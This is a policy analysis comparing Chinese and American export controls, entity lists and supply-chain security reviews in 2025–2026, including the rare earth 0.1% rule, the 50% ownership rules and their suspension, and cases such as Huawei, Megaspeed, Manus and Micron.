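On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM used Article 49 openly for the first time, in Announcement No. 61. The announcement covers 13 rare earth metals, alloys and oxides, and two kinds of products made from them. One is permanent magnets and the parts, components and modules that contain them. The other is sputtering targets, the blocks of material from which chipmakers deposit thin metal films.

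Article 1 follows the three categories of Article 49. Under clause (a), a foreign company needs a MOFCOM licence to export a listed magnet, part or target made outside China if controlled Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of the item's value. Under clause (c), it also needs a licence to export listed Chinese-made items that are already abroad.

Clause (b) covers listed items produced abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separating, smelting or recycling rare earths or for making magnets. In the Chinese text, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025), the words "originating in China" describe the technology. *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, interprets them the same way. A magnet plant in Vietnam that used Australian ore and a Chinese process would therefore have needed Beijing's permission to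 sell its magnets to Japan. One English translation appears to require that the rare earths themselves come from China, which would make the clause much narrower.

A companion notice, Announcement No. 62, lists the technologies. It also bars Chinese citizens and companies from helping rare earth producers abroad unless they have a licence, much as the United States had barred Americans from supporting advanced chip-making in China.

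| | United States | China, Announcement No. 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made goods covered | Potentially any product | Rare earth materials, magnets, parts containing them, sputtering targets |
| Content threshold | More than 25%; more than 10% for embargoed countries; none for some sensitive goods | 0.1% or more |
| Content that counts | American parts that would need a licence for that destination | Listed Chinese rare earths, whatever the destination |
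| Percentage of what | The whole product exported | The magnet, target, or part containing the magnet |
| Technology rule | Twelve rules, each limited by product and by destination, buyer or use | Five kinds of rare earth technology, all destinations |
| Licence decisions | Separate provisions for each product, country and buyer | Set out in the same notice |
| Notice to the next buyer | Optional certificate | Compulsory declaration |

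The thresholds differ widely in practice. If a $200 magnet assembly contains $0.30 of controlled Chinese material, or 0.15% of its value, the maker needs a Chinese licence to export it. The maker would need one even if the material were worth only $0.20. A 25% rule would apply only if the assembly contained more than $50 of controlled material, and a 10% rule only if it contained more than $20.

The value the percentage is measured against matters almost as much. If the same assembly goes into a $5,000 machine, the 30 cents is 0.006% of the machine's value, far below even the Chinese threshold. Under the American rule, the machine's maker would measure against the $5,000 because it exports the whole machine. Announcement No. 61 lists magnets and the parts, components and modules that contain them, and a finished machine is not obviously any of these. But the notice also includes a model declaration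 for companies to pass down the supply chain, which applies the test to any product that "can be used independently". MOFCOM did not explain how this wording relates to the list. The declaration also sets the threshold at "more than" 0.1%, while Article 1 sets it at 0.1% or more.

BIS gives manufacturers several pages of guidance on which prices to use and what to do when buyer and seller belong to the same group. The Chinese notice has nothing comparable, even though, at such a low threshold, small changes in the price of dysprosium could determine whether a part needs a licence.

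Under MOFCOM's notice, officials will "in principle" refuse applications for exports to foreign military users or to companies on China's control list or watch list, and for exports intended for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or military use. Military use includes anything that might improve "potential military capabilities", which could cover a lot of ordinary industry. Officials will decide case by case on applications involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. The chip thresholds, 14 nanometres for logic and 256 layers for memory, are almost identical to those in American controls, according to Geopolitechs. Humanitarian shipments need no licence, but the exporter must notify MOFCOM within ten working days.

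These presumptions matter more in China's system than they would in the American one, because Announcement No. 61 requires a licence for every listed item, whatever the destination, so each sale depends on an official's decision. Many everyday foreign products can be subject to US rules and still need no licence.

Cui argues that China's system was still more restrained than the American one. China controlled just over 900 items, compared with more than 3,000 in the United States, and applied its rules abroad only to rare earths. It also singled out no country, while the American regulations sort countries into groups and put China on all but one of the lists of the most restricted countries. A scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had argued that China was escalating, because an American equivalent would require a licence for every sale, anywhere in the world,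 of any chip made with US technology.

China's rule covered far fewer products than the American one, but for those products it claimed authority over trade between any two countries. A Korean company would have needed China's permission to sell magnets to Brazil, though it does not normally need American permission to sell chips there. Applying the rule to all countries alike may be fairer in principle, but it gave many more governments a reason to object.

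### The two 50% rules

Under the American 50% rule, ownership may be direct or indirect, and BIS adds together the shares of different listed owners (Federal Register, 2025). If two listed companies each hold a quarter of a third company, the third is covered, even though neither controls it. All the restrictions of a listing then apply to it automatically.

China's version, a single phrase in Article 2 of Announcement No. 61, extends the presumption of denial to subsidiaries and branches in which a listed company holds 50% or more. It does not provide for adding up several owners' shares. According to White & Case, it appears to apply only to the items in that notice, and it does not cover the Unreliable Entity List. Jones Day, another law firm, warns in *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* that subsidiaries of companies on that list may still face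 strict scrutiny in practice.

The Chinese clause covered subsidiaries of companies on MOFCOM's watch list, which made it harder to obey because, as White & Case noted, MOFCOM had not yet published that list when the notice came out. At that point, an exporter could identify its customer's owners and still not know whether the parent company was on the list.

Cui counts over 1,100 mainland Chinese entities on the American list and 82 names on China's control list, 74 of them American and the rest Taiwanese. He estimates that the American rule raised the number of restricted Chinese companies to many thousands, but BIS expected that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by only 245. Both may be right, because companies have little reason to apply for a licence that BIS will presumably refuse. Most of the rule's effect would then be in sales that companies never attempt.

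### From the American rule to the truce

American and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid on 14 and 15 September 2025 and reported progress. BIS had added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List two days before the talks, and it added 11 more the day after they ended. On 29 September BIS issued the 50% rule. MOFCOM condemned the rule about an hour later and promised "necessary measures". On 9 October MOFCOM published Announcement No. 61, along with other controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials.

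American officials said the move was unexpected. One told the Financial Times that Beijing could not have drafted such complex rules in two weeks and had used the American rule as an excuse. Cui largely agrees that the drafting must have started earlier. China had been preparing for years to apply export controls abroad, and Article 49 had been public for twelve months. This preparation helps explain how MOFCOM could act ten days after the American rule. It already had the legal power and a list of controlled rare earths, and the 50% clause, which both law firms describe as a direct response to Washington, took up only one parenthesis.

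MOFCOM gave a different reason. Its spokesperson said foreign organisations had been passing on Chinese rare earths, sometimes after processing, for military use. The ministry described controls on such items as common international practice in a statement reposted by SMM, a metals information service. Diversion to foreign armies would be a reason to control foreign-made magnets, but it does not explain why the rule appeared that week.

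The two governments suspended these closely matched rules within days of each other. The White House announced the terms in a fact sheet on 1 November 2025, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. MOFCOM suspended Announcement No. 61 on 7 November, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 61 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce* (2025). BIS suspended its 50% rule for a year from 10 November, under a regulation that also reinstates the rule on 10 November 2026 without any further decision.

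The American rule had been in force for six weeks, and clause (c) of the Chinese notice, which covers Chinese-made goods already abroad, for four. Clauses (a) and (b) were due to start on 1 December 2025 but did not. Nobody has yet had to apply for a licence under the 0.1% test, and there are no figures on how it would affect trade.

Both governments extended the pause to 10 January 2027. BIS acted first, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). AsiaOne reported that MOFCOM followed on 9 November 2026, one day before its own suspension was due to lapse, in a short statement that gave no reasons. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that the two sides formalised the extension before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi.

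That meeting did not produce a longer-term agreement on these rules. The following week China extended its separate pause on mineral restrictions aimed at the United States, but only to 27 January. The two presidents planned to meet again at a G20 summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). In early December the deadline for Announcement No. 61 and the American 50% rule was still 10 January. If both pauses lapse, the American rule will resume after a 14-month pause, and China's threshold for foreign-made goods will apply for the first time.

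### The licences that stayed in force

The truce left an earlier Chinese control in place. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025), issued on 4 April 2025, requires a licence to export seven rare earths from China: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. It covers the metals, their alloys, oxides and compounds, and some magnets that contain them. Terbium and dysprosium matter most to many manufacturers because they keep magnets working at high temperatures in electric motors and missiles.

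This is ordinary export licensing. The obligation falls on the exporter in China, and the control ends with the sale unless the licence has conditions attached. Announcement No. 61 extended controls on the same seven elements to goods made with them in other countries. The October package also added five elements, including holmium and ytterbium, and the truce suspended that addition too. But Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) confirms that exporters still needed case-by-case licences for the original seven in December 2026.

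The truce was supposed to make those licences easier to get. According to the National Law Review, China was to issue general licences for exports of rare earths and several other minerals to American users and their suppliers around the world. A general licence saves time, but MOFCOM decides who gets one, so Beijing can withdraw the concession without changing any rule.

Magnet exports to Japan and South Korea collapsed in the spring of 2025, months before Announcement No. 61, so the measured effects on trade come from the April licences. Part of the collapse was probably delay, since exporters had to learn a new procedure and customs officers may hold any shipment while they question whether its contents are on the list.

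Exports later recovered to some countries but not to others, which delay does not explain. Announcement No. 18 sets the same requirements for every country. Differences in demand, or in how well buyers documented their applications, might account for some of the gap. Licensing decisions are the more likely cause of the rest, particularly for Japan, whose supplies fell in early 2026 after Beijing signalled stricter licensing. The Japanese case also shows that MOFCOM could single out one country's buyers through conventional licensing, without a rule on foreign-made goods.

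Rare earth prices inside China also came under pressure in the months after April 2025 because overseas orders had fallen, according to *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*, an October 2025 note from the consultancy Project Blue. Project Blue expected the October controls to have a similar effect, with buyers abroad paying well above the Chinese price. Chinese producers thus bore some of the cost of the licences, while magnet makers in China could buy the same metals for less than their foreign competitors.

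## How entity lists spread

An entity list publicly names the organizations it restricts, whereas a licensing officer can slow shipments to one country's buyers without announcing it, as Beijing seems to have done to Japan. An entity list is also easier to write than a product control, because nobody has to define the goods.

### Getting on the American list and off it

Any agency on the committee that runs the Entity List can propose a name. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee votes within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait. Adding a firm takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. If only the four regular members take part, three of them can list a firm over the fourth's objection, and any one of them can later block its removal. An agency that loses a vote can appeal to two higher bodies and then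 to the president. A listed firm can ask BIS to remove it, and BIS grants some of these requests, but a firm it refuses can challenge the decision only in court.

The committee can add a company to the list because of a risk. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Six belong to the group around Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting advanced chips to China and that was once a major customer of the chip designer Nvidia. The seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department cited a significant risk that the seven were diverting chips or could become involved in diverting them.

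Corporate records show that Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in June 2024, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit on rented computing power, which new cloud companies commonly want before they buy chips. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Alibaba insists Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips. Even if that is true, the listing could still be lawful, because the committee did not have to find that any diversion had happened. Because the 50% rule was suspended, the department also had to name Megaspeed's parent and four subsidiaries individually.

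### From weapons programmes to technological rivalry

When BIS widened the grounds for listing in 2008, it had a practical argument. Licence requirements for a whole country or product were too broad if the problem was a few buyers, and cutting a buyer off altogether could be too harsh. A listing would let officials examine that buyer's orders in advance and leave other trade alone. BIS's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008) gave five examples of conduct that could justify it:

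- supporting terrorists
- strengthening governments that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism
- dealing in conventional weapons against American interests
- obstructing checks on how a buyer uses American goods
- behaving in a way that risks a breach of the export rules

The committee is not limited to these examples, and the change was larger than they suggest. The original list was about what a buyer might do with a product. From 2008 the committee could cut a firm off from American products for conduct that involved no American goods. One commenter on the draft feared that foreign manufacturers would respond by designing American parts out of their products, and CSIS gave the same warning in 2026.

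BIS gradually made human rights a ground for listing. The draft of the 2008 rule mentioned actions that harmed the rights of citizens in terrorism-sponsoring states, but BIS dropped the phrase from the final version to make the example clearer. In 2020 it nonetheless listed Changji Esquel Textile, a company in Xinjiang, over forced labour. The company sued, and in 2022 a federal appeals court affirmed that BIS could list firms for human rights reasons, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. The following March, BIS (2023) added the protection of human rights worldwide to the criteria. BIS's *Commerce Adds Eleven to Entity List for Human Rights Abuses* (2023) announced the first listings under the new wording, in Burma, China, Nicaragua and Russia, and described the change as confirming BIS's long-held position.

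No criterion mentions technological rivalry, and the committee has not needed one because "national security or foreign policy interests" is broad enough to cover it. The best-known case began on a conventional ground. In May 2019, just after trade talks with China had broken down, the Commerce Department listed Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates, citing an American indictment that accused the company of breaking sanctions on Iran. A week later President Trump called Huawei very dangerous and said in the same remarks that it might be included in a trade deal. There was a plausible reason for denying Huawei exports, but the president was offering to bargain with the listing almost from the start. A trade concession such as Chinese purchases of soybeans would not have reduced any risk of Huawei spying on telephone networks.

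The US Entity List still binds companies far from the United States. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch, which had reported itself, agreed to a penalty of about $36 million for supplying Huawei with some $72 million of sensors and software between 2020 and 2024. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from a Shenzhen city agency, reports that Bosch made the core chips for most of the sensor models in its own German factory, on machines from a non-American supplier. But those machines were products of controlled American technology, so the foreign direct product rule applied. Bosch's compliance staff had also wrongly decided that the rule covered only hardware.

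The United States listed more companies as it widened the grounds for listing. It added about 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018, then about 50 a year, and then 264 in 2024. CSIS notes that the government listed many of these companies for helping Russia evade export controls, so the increase is an imperfect measure of rivalry with China. The counts also exclude two other American blacklists, kept by the Pentagon and the Treasury, which each include more than 100 Chinese companies.

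### China's separate lists

The American committee puts nearly every kind of offender on one list. China divides them among several, under different laws.

| List | Who goes on it | Main effect | Way off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List | Foreign firms that cut off Chinese partners for non-commercial reasons, or otherwise harm Chinese interests | Bans on trade with China and on new investment there | Correct the conduct |
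| Control list | Foreign buyers that break end-use rules or may endanger China's security | No dual-use goods from China, and none of Chinese origin from anywhere else | Apply once the grounds no longer hold |
| Watch list | Foreign buyers whose end use MOFCOM cannot verify | Slower and stricter licensing | Cooperate with verification |
| "Malicious entity" list | Foreigners who promote or help carry out "improper" foreign measures | Visa bans, asset freezes, fines, bans on deals and data transfers | Show that they have corrected the conduct and undone its effects |

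MOFCOM announced the Unreliable Entity List two weeks after the Huawei listing but named no firms until February 2023. The list has since become a routine part of trade diplomacy. China listed 11 American firms on 4 April 2025, during the tariff dispute, and later suspended the measures. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports a further two months' suspension from 10 November, to carry out the results of the eighth round of trade talks with Washington. That explanation does not mention the firms' conduct. This is coercion by the test of whether a control ends with the danger or with a concession. The ministry also invited Chinese companies to apply for permission to deal with the 11 firms, so a suspension may not restore normal trade.

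The watch list is a milder stage before the control list. Exporters can still supply a firm on the watch list, but they cannot use a general licence. They must submit a risk assessment of the buyer and a written promise about end use, and the usual deadline for a decision does not apply. An open-ended review might harm a manufacturer that depends on regular deliveries almost as much as a ban.

The fourth list comes from State Council Decree No. 835, which Premier Li Qiang signed on 13 April 2026 and took effect at once. (Decree No. 834, issued shortly before, deals with supply chains.) It counters the American method of control by targeting foreign companies' decisions about whether to comply. The State Council's legal department first decides whether a foreign measure is improper. It considers whether the measure breaks international law, whether the foreign state has a proper connection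 with the conduct it regulates, and whether the measure harms China or its companies. Once the department announces that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so, although Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption. Officials may then list foreigners who take part, and a Chinese company that loses business may sue for compensation.

A European supplier that stops selling to a Chinese company because the company is on the American Entity List risks frozen assets in China and a lawsuit if Beijing has declared the listing improper. If the supplier keeps selling, it risks a penalty like Bosch's. The law firm Fangda Partners warns that companies increase their risk in China if they automatically end deals with partners on a foreign list, and it recommends deciding case by case. Such decisions are slower and cost more, and Beijing may partly intend that.

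The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* uses the name "List of Unreliable Entities" for the decree's list, while Fangda describes a new and separate Malicious Entity List. Fangda's reading is more likely, since the decree has its own trigger and takes its penalties from the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. That law also has its own blacklist, and Fangda counts more than 200 foreign entities across all the lists.

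The decree's ban on complying with certain foreign laws follows the model of the blocking statute that the European Union adopted in 1996 to shield its companies from American sanctions. Geopolitechs considers the Chinese version more assertive because it adds a punitive list. MOFCOM issued blocking rules in 2021 but made no formal order under them until 2 May 2026, when it blocked certain American measures. It relied on the 2021 rules even though the new decree was already in force. Unlike the decree, the 2021 rules apply only when a foreign law stops Chinese companies from trading normally with a third country, as American secondary sanctions do.

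### The listings of 2025 and 2026

TechInsights, a Canadian company, takes chips apart and reports how they were made and by whom. In 2023 its analysts found an advanced Chinese-made processor in a new Huawei phone, despite American controls meant to prevent such chips. On 9 October 2025, the same day as its rare earth rules, China put the company on the Unreliable Entity List along with a group of mostly American defence firms. MOFCOM accused the group of military cooperation with Taiwan, hostile remarks about China and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. Only the last charge fits TechInsights well. The listing bars Chinese organisations from doing business with the company or giving it information.

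Beijing's ban on dealings with TechInsights did little to deny it sensitive technology, because the firm can buy a Huawei phone in a shop and was not seeking goods with military uses. But TechInsights did have business in China to lose, and other research firms could conclude that they will lose business if their findings help American regulators. The ban on sharing information with TechInsights is arguably protective, since Beijing might reasonably want to keep industrial data from a firm whose reports foreign officials read, but the ban on all other business goes well beyond that purpose.

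The Japanese listings are harder to classify. On 24 February 2026 MOFCOM put 20 Japanese bodies, including Mitsubishi Shipbuilding, on the control list and 20 more, including the car maker Subaru, on the watch list. Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry on the control list group records that the ban took effect the same day. On 29 June the ministry added another 20 names to each list. The control list additions included the National Institute for Defense Studies, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry.

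In a statement translated by the newsletter Sinocism, MOFCOM said the February listings were meant to halt Japan's "re-militarization" and its alleged pursuit of nuclear weapons. It said Japan had since shown "no contrition", deployed offensive weapons and launched missiles outside its territory. It also said that the 20 firms on the new control list helped to increase Japan's military strength, and that it could not verify the end users or end uses of the 20 on the watch list. It hoped Japan would "change its erroneous conduct".

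China was using the listed firms to put pressure on the Japanese government. Mitsubishi Shipbuilding cannot change Japan's defence policy, and the firms named in June were listed because of what the government had done since February. Still, if Japanese rearmament is the danger, as Beijing maintains, then keeping dual-use goods from a naval shipbuilder is denial in the ordinary sense, and the concession China wants is related to that danger. The watch list is closer to a safety control, because a company can apply to leave it by letting Chinese officials check its end use, which the company controls. However, MOFCOM "may" remove the company and is not obliged to.

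The American case began with a different blacklist, the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", which was enlarged on 8 June 2026 to include Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the car maker BYD. Beijing said it "firmly opposed" the move, according to CNA's *Beijing says 'firmly opposed' to US blacklist of Chinese companies* (2026). Alibaba went to court, and in October a federal judge in California issued a preliminary ruling blocking some restrictions related to lobbying, according to 凤凰网's *阿里巴巴回应子公司被列入美实体清单* (2026).

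On 22 June, before the courts had ruled, MOFCOM added 10 American firms to China's control list, and the finance ministry barred government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies, including Lockheed Martin. The procurement ban exempts American-owned companies inside China. MOFCOM (2026) justified the control listings on grounds of national security and non-proliferation and, in the same sentence, as a response to the Pentagon's "egregious practice". It called the American companies military-related and said China had "no choice but to take countermeasures".

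This is coercion by the test, because the ministry urged Washington to stop enlarging the Pentagon list, and a shorter list would not make an American drone less useful to an army. The denial argument is also weak because China had already banned dual-use exports to American military users in December 2024, as the Japanese export control centre CISTEC points out in *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026). To the extent that the 10 firms were military users, they had lost their supplies 18 months earlier.

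The listings did add restrictions for firms with both military and civilian customers. Two of the 10 listed firms, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build a rare earth industry outside China. The Pentagon is MP Materials' largest shareholder, so the military label has some basis, but the company also has a contract to supply magnets to Apple. A ban on all dual-use goods affects both kinds of work, and it covers Chinese-origin goods bought in third countries. MOFCOM very likely recognized that the listings would benefit China's own producers.

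### Beijing's justification

China defends its lists mainly as reciprocity, and much of that defence is sound. The American criteria let officials list a firm for conduct unrelated to American goods. Huawei's listing also preceded every Chinese blacklist of foreign companies described here, and the Pentagon's additions came two weeks before the June countermeasures. China's control list is also far shorter than the American list, by Cui's count of the latter. The 50 additions of 2026 would bring China's list to about 130 names, if nothing else had changed.

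MOFCOM also described its listings of Japanese bodies as lawful, limited to a small number and to dual-use goods, and no threat to normal trade. It said "honest and law-abiding" firms have nothing to worry about. That assurance is less convincing, because the ministry put firms on the control list for contributing to Japan's defence, which a law-abiding Japanese company may do, and did not accuse them of breaking Chinese law. Reciprocity explains why China retaliates against the United States, but it doesn't explain these listings, since Japan had not blacklisted 40 Chinese companies beforehand.

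China's foreign ministry usually complains that Washington "overstretches" national security. The same objection applies to Chinese rules that let officials list a foreigner for harming China's "development interests". Each government can defend its broad criteria by pointing to the other's, and neither has a reason to narrow its own first.

### The listings Washington held back

On 16 June 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration had held off listing more than 100 companies, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chip maker CXMT. The interagency committee had approved the additions in 2025. Reuters' sources said the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, a motive also reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

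These cases were significant by the committee's own standards. The Shenzhen bulletin's summary of the reporting mentions companies with links to Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025, and dozens that had sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. At least 75 of the companies worked on advanced chips, chip-making equipment or AI models. A State Department official had earlier accused DeepSeek of trying to obtain American chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. The report also said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had been avoiding listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions.

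The account depends on unnamed officials, but the public record supports it. Philip Luck of CSIS observed that by June the United States had made no additions to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. CSIS attributes the pause to the October 2025 talks in Busan. Export controls had become part of the negotiations, so Washington in effect stopped any control that might affect China. BIS did not explain the gap, but replied that the list is one of many tools it uses.

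The procedure made the delay easy. Supplement No. 5 sets a deadline for the committee's vote and treats the result as clearance to publish, but sets no deadline for publication. Once the committee has voted, political appointees can leave the names unpublished without overruling anyone or giving reasons. A rule requiring either publication within a fixed time or a written decision to withhold would at least have made someone responsible.

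It is unclear whether this was coercion, because nobody has shown that Washington threatened to publish the names unless Beijing conceded something. A government may also prudently hold back a justified listing to avoid a new cutoff of rare earths. But the committee had found specific risks, and the administration suspended action for reasons unrelated to them. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, concluded that trade policy was constraining a key security tool. Once the story was public, Washington could also threaten to publish the names later, whether or not it had planned to. The delay also gave the companies time to stock up on American goods, so a later listing would deny them less.

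Beijing understood the decision as a diplomatic gesture. Its foreign ministry repeated its objection to the Entity List, while an expert quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay, if true, "a positive signal" for relations. If Chinese officials see holding back a listing as friendly, they will see the next listing as hostile, even when the evidence of diversion is good.

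The Megaspeed listings in November were an early test of this. They covered companies in South-East Asia, including a unit of Alibaba, which promised to contest that unit's listing. The next day China extended its pause on mineral restrictions against the United States. It may have decided to do so beforehand, and it probably found these listings easier to tolerate than a listing of DeepSeek because the firms were outside China.

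## How supply-chain reviews spread

A state can use an export control to put pressure on others only if it supplies goods that they cannot easily get elsewhere. With a supply-chain review, it needs only a market that foreign companies want to stay in. China has had such a market for decades, so it could copy these reviews and use them effectively without first finding goods that others depend on.

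| What officials examine | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign purchase of a company | CFIUS; the president can block a deal | Security review office in the state planning agency |
| Network and computing products | Commerce Department's technology-transaction rules | Cybersecurity review |
| Electronic devices on general sale | The telecoms regulator's Covered List | MOFCOM's foreign-trade security investigations |
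| A supplier's decision to leave | No direct equivalent | Decree No. 834 |

### The American reviews

President Ford set up CFIUS in 1975 to study foreign investment. Congress gave the president power to block purchases in 1988, and in 2018 it extended the reviews to some minority stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data. The committee has 45 days for a first review and usually another 45 for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide. Most filings are voluntary, but the committee can examine an unfiled deal years after it closes and demand a sale. In 2019 it made a Chinese company sell the dating app Grindr. The committee gave no public reason, but the app held users' locations and HIV status, which a foreign intelligence service could use for blackmail.

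An investment review cannot stop a foreign company from simply selling its products. In May 2019 President Trump signed an order that lets the Commerce Department ban dealings in information and communications technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. The department issued its first ban under this order in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, whose software had deep access to its customers' computers. In January 2025 the department issued a rule that covered a type of product instead of a single company, barring Chinese and Russian software and hardware for internet-connected cars.

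The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, must approve most devices that emit radio signals before anyone can sell them in the United States. It refuses approval to anything on its Covered List, which in practice keeps the product out of the country. *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), from Japan's trade promotion agency JETRO, explains that the FCC leaves it to others to judge the risk and acts on a finding by Congress, a national security agency, an interagency body, or the Commerce Department under its technology-transaction rules.

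The first list, in March 2021, named five Chinese companies. In December 2025 the FCC began adding whole classes of product: foreign-made drones, then home routers, and on 28 July 2026 mobile robots and network-connected power inverters. (An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current of the grid.) A device counts as "foreign-produced", and so falls under the listing, unless it is made in the United States and American parts generally account for more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029.

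The cybersecurity concern makes sense for inverters. Installers monitor and update many of them over the internet, and someone who controlled enough of them could disturb the grid by switching them off together. It is less clear why the place of manufacture should determine which inverters are covered, because a factory's location is a poor guide to who writes the firmware or can change it later. The July listing covers inverters that an American company makes in Mexico, but not ones that a Chinese company makes in Texas with enough American parts. Location does matter to the government's other concern, that dependence on foreign supply endangers economic security.

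A manufacturer applying for an exemption must disclose its owners, the nationalities of its directors and the origin of its parts and software. It must also submit a plan to start or expand production in the United States, with spending figures and quarterly progress reports. JETRO expects officials to use exemptions to let many non-Chinese companies back in, as they have with drones and routers. A new factory would reduce dependence on imports, which is one of the stated dangers, but it would do nothing about tampering. The production requirement also gives Washington a way to extract investment from allied countries' companies that it does not suspect of anything.

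At first a listing affected only new models. In October 2025 the FCC gave itself the power to stop imports and sales of models it had already approved, and on 26 June 2026 it used that power on certain equipment it had listed in 2024 or earlier. People who already own such equipment may keep using it.

### Investment screening and the Manus case

China screens foreign purchases through its counterpart to CFIUS, run by an interagency office in the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Reviews follow fixed stages and can end with conditions or an order for the buyer to sell. Buyers have less protection than in the United States. The Foreign Investment Law of 2019 makes a security review decision final. Nobody can challenge an American president's decision on its merits either, but a federal appeals court held in 2014 that the government must show a foreign buyer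 the unclassified evidence against it.

The review's best-known case is Meta's purchase of Manus, which makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for its user. Manus had moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in summer 2025. Meta offered $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and several Chinese ministries stepped in within two weeks of the announcement, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). In April 2026 the review office prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that it was independent again.

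Chinese rules cover investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", but Meta, an American company, was buying Manus, a Singaporean one. Beijing apparently counted Manus as Chinese because its engineers had developed the technology in China. CFIUS has made claims nearly as broad. In 2021 it objected to a Chinese fund's purchase of Magnachip, which made its chips in South Korea but was registered in Delaware and listed in New York, and the parties abandoned the deal. China could enforce its order partly because Meta had revenue to lose there. Meta's apps are blocked in China, but Chinese companies spend billions of dollars a year advertising on them.

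It is unclear whether the sale endangered China's security. A government may reasonably want to keep valuable know-how from a rival's companies, and CFIUS has stopped purchases for that reason, but Manus sold a general-purpose assistant with no obvious connection to weapons or infrastructure. Beijing may have worried more that other founders would follow Manus's example. 荣 quotes the Fudan Development Institute, a Shanghai think tank, which criticised Manus for going abroad "bath-style", meaning that it developed technology in China, washed off its Chinese identity in Singapore and sold itself to an American giant. If other founders had done the same, China could have lost a good part of its AI industry without anyone exporting a controlled item. Beijing does not appear to have asked for anything in return for approval, so the decision looks like denial, although it came late for that purpose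 because the core staff had already been in Singapore for most of a year.

### The cybersecurity review and Micron

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs a cybersecurity review of network products that operators of critical infrastructure want to buy. The review's legal basis is older than the American technology-transaction rules. China later extended the review to companies' data and share listings. In 2021 the regulator used it against the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, which had listed its shares in New York without the Communist Party's approval, and app stores had to remove Didi's apps.

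In spring 2023, a few months after Washington restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, China's cyberspace regulator opened a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. In May the regulator announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no technical findings. Micron estimated that the decision put at risk about half of its revenue from customers based in China.

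The concern had some basis. A solid-state drive runs its own firmware, which an intelligence agency could alter, so a cautious government might not want drives from a rival country's company in its power stations. The case against plain memory chips is much weaker, since they store what the processor sends them and have no connection of their own to the outside. Chang and Hmaidi (2023), in *A law to rein in tech firms*, point out that the regulator acted against no other foreign chip-maker, although others had comparable security records. A real worry about foreign memory would have covered the South Korean suppliers too. Their chips could replace Micron's, so China could ban Micron with little disruption.

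The Micron decision was narrower than the FCC's recent listings. It applied to buyers in critical infrastructure, and Chinese phone and computer makers could keep using Micron's chips.

### Decree No. 834

On 7 April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published Decree No. 834 on the security of industrial and supply chains, with immediate effect. Much of it is contingency planning. Ministries must list critical sectors, watch for shortages and build reserves, and in an emergency the State Council can direct production and transport. Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* cites a justice ministry official who noted that other countries had already passed laws of this kind. The United States had ordered reviews of its own supplies of chips, batteries, minerals and medicines in 2021. China also has reason to fear being cut off, since it has lost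 access to the best foreign chips.

Articles 14 and 15 add powers to retaliate. If a foreign state discriminates against China in supply chains, Article 14 allows a security investigation followed by trade restrictions or "special fees". Article 15 lets ministries investigate a foreign company that breaks normal market principles, interrupts normal transactions with Chinese partners or discriminates against them, if this causes or threatens substantial harm to China's supply chains. The State Council can then ban the company from trading with China, restrict its investment there, and extend the measures to businesses the company controls.

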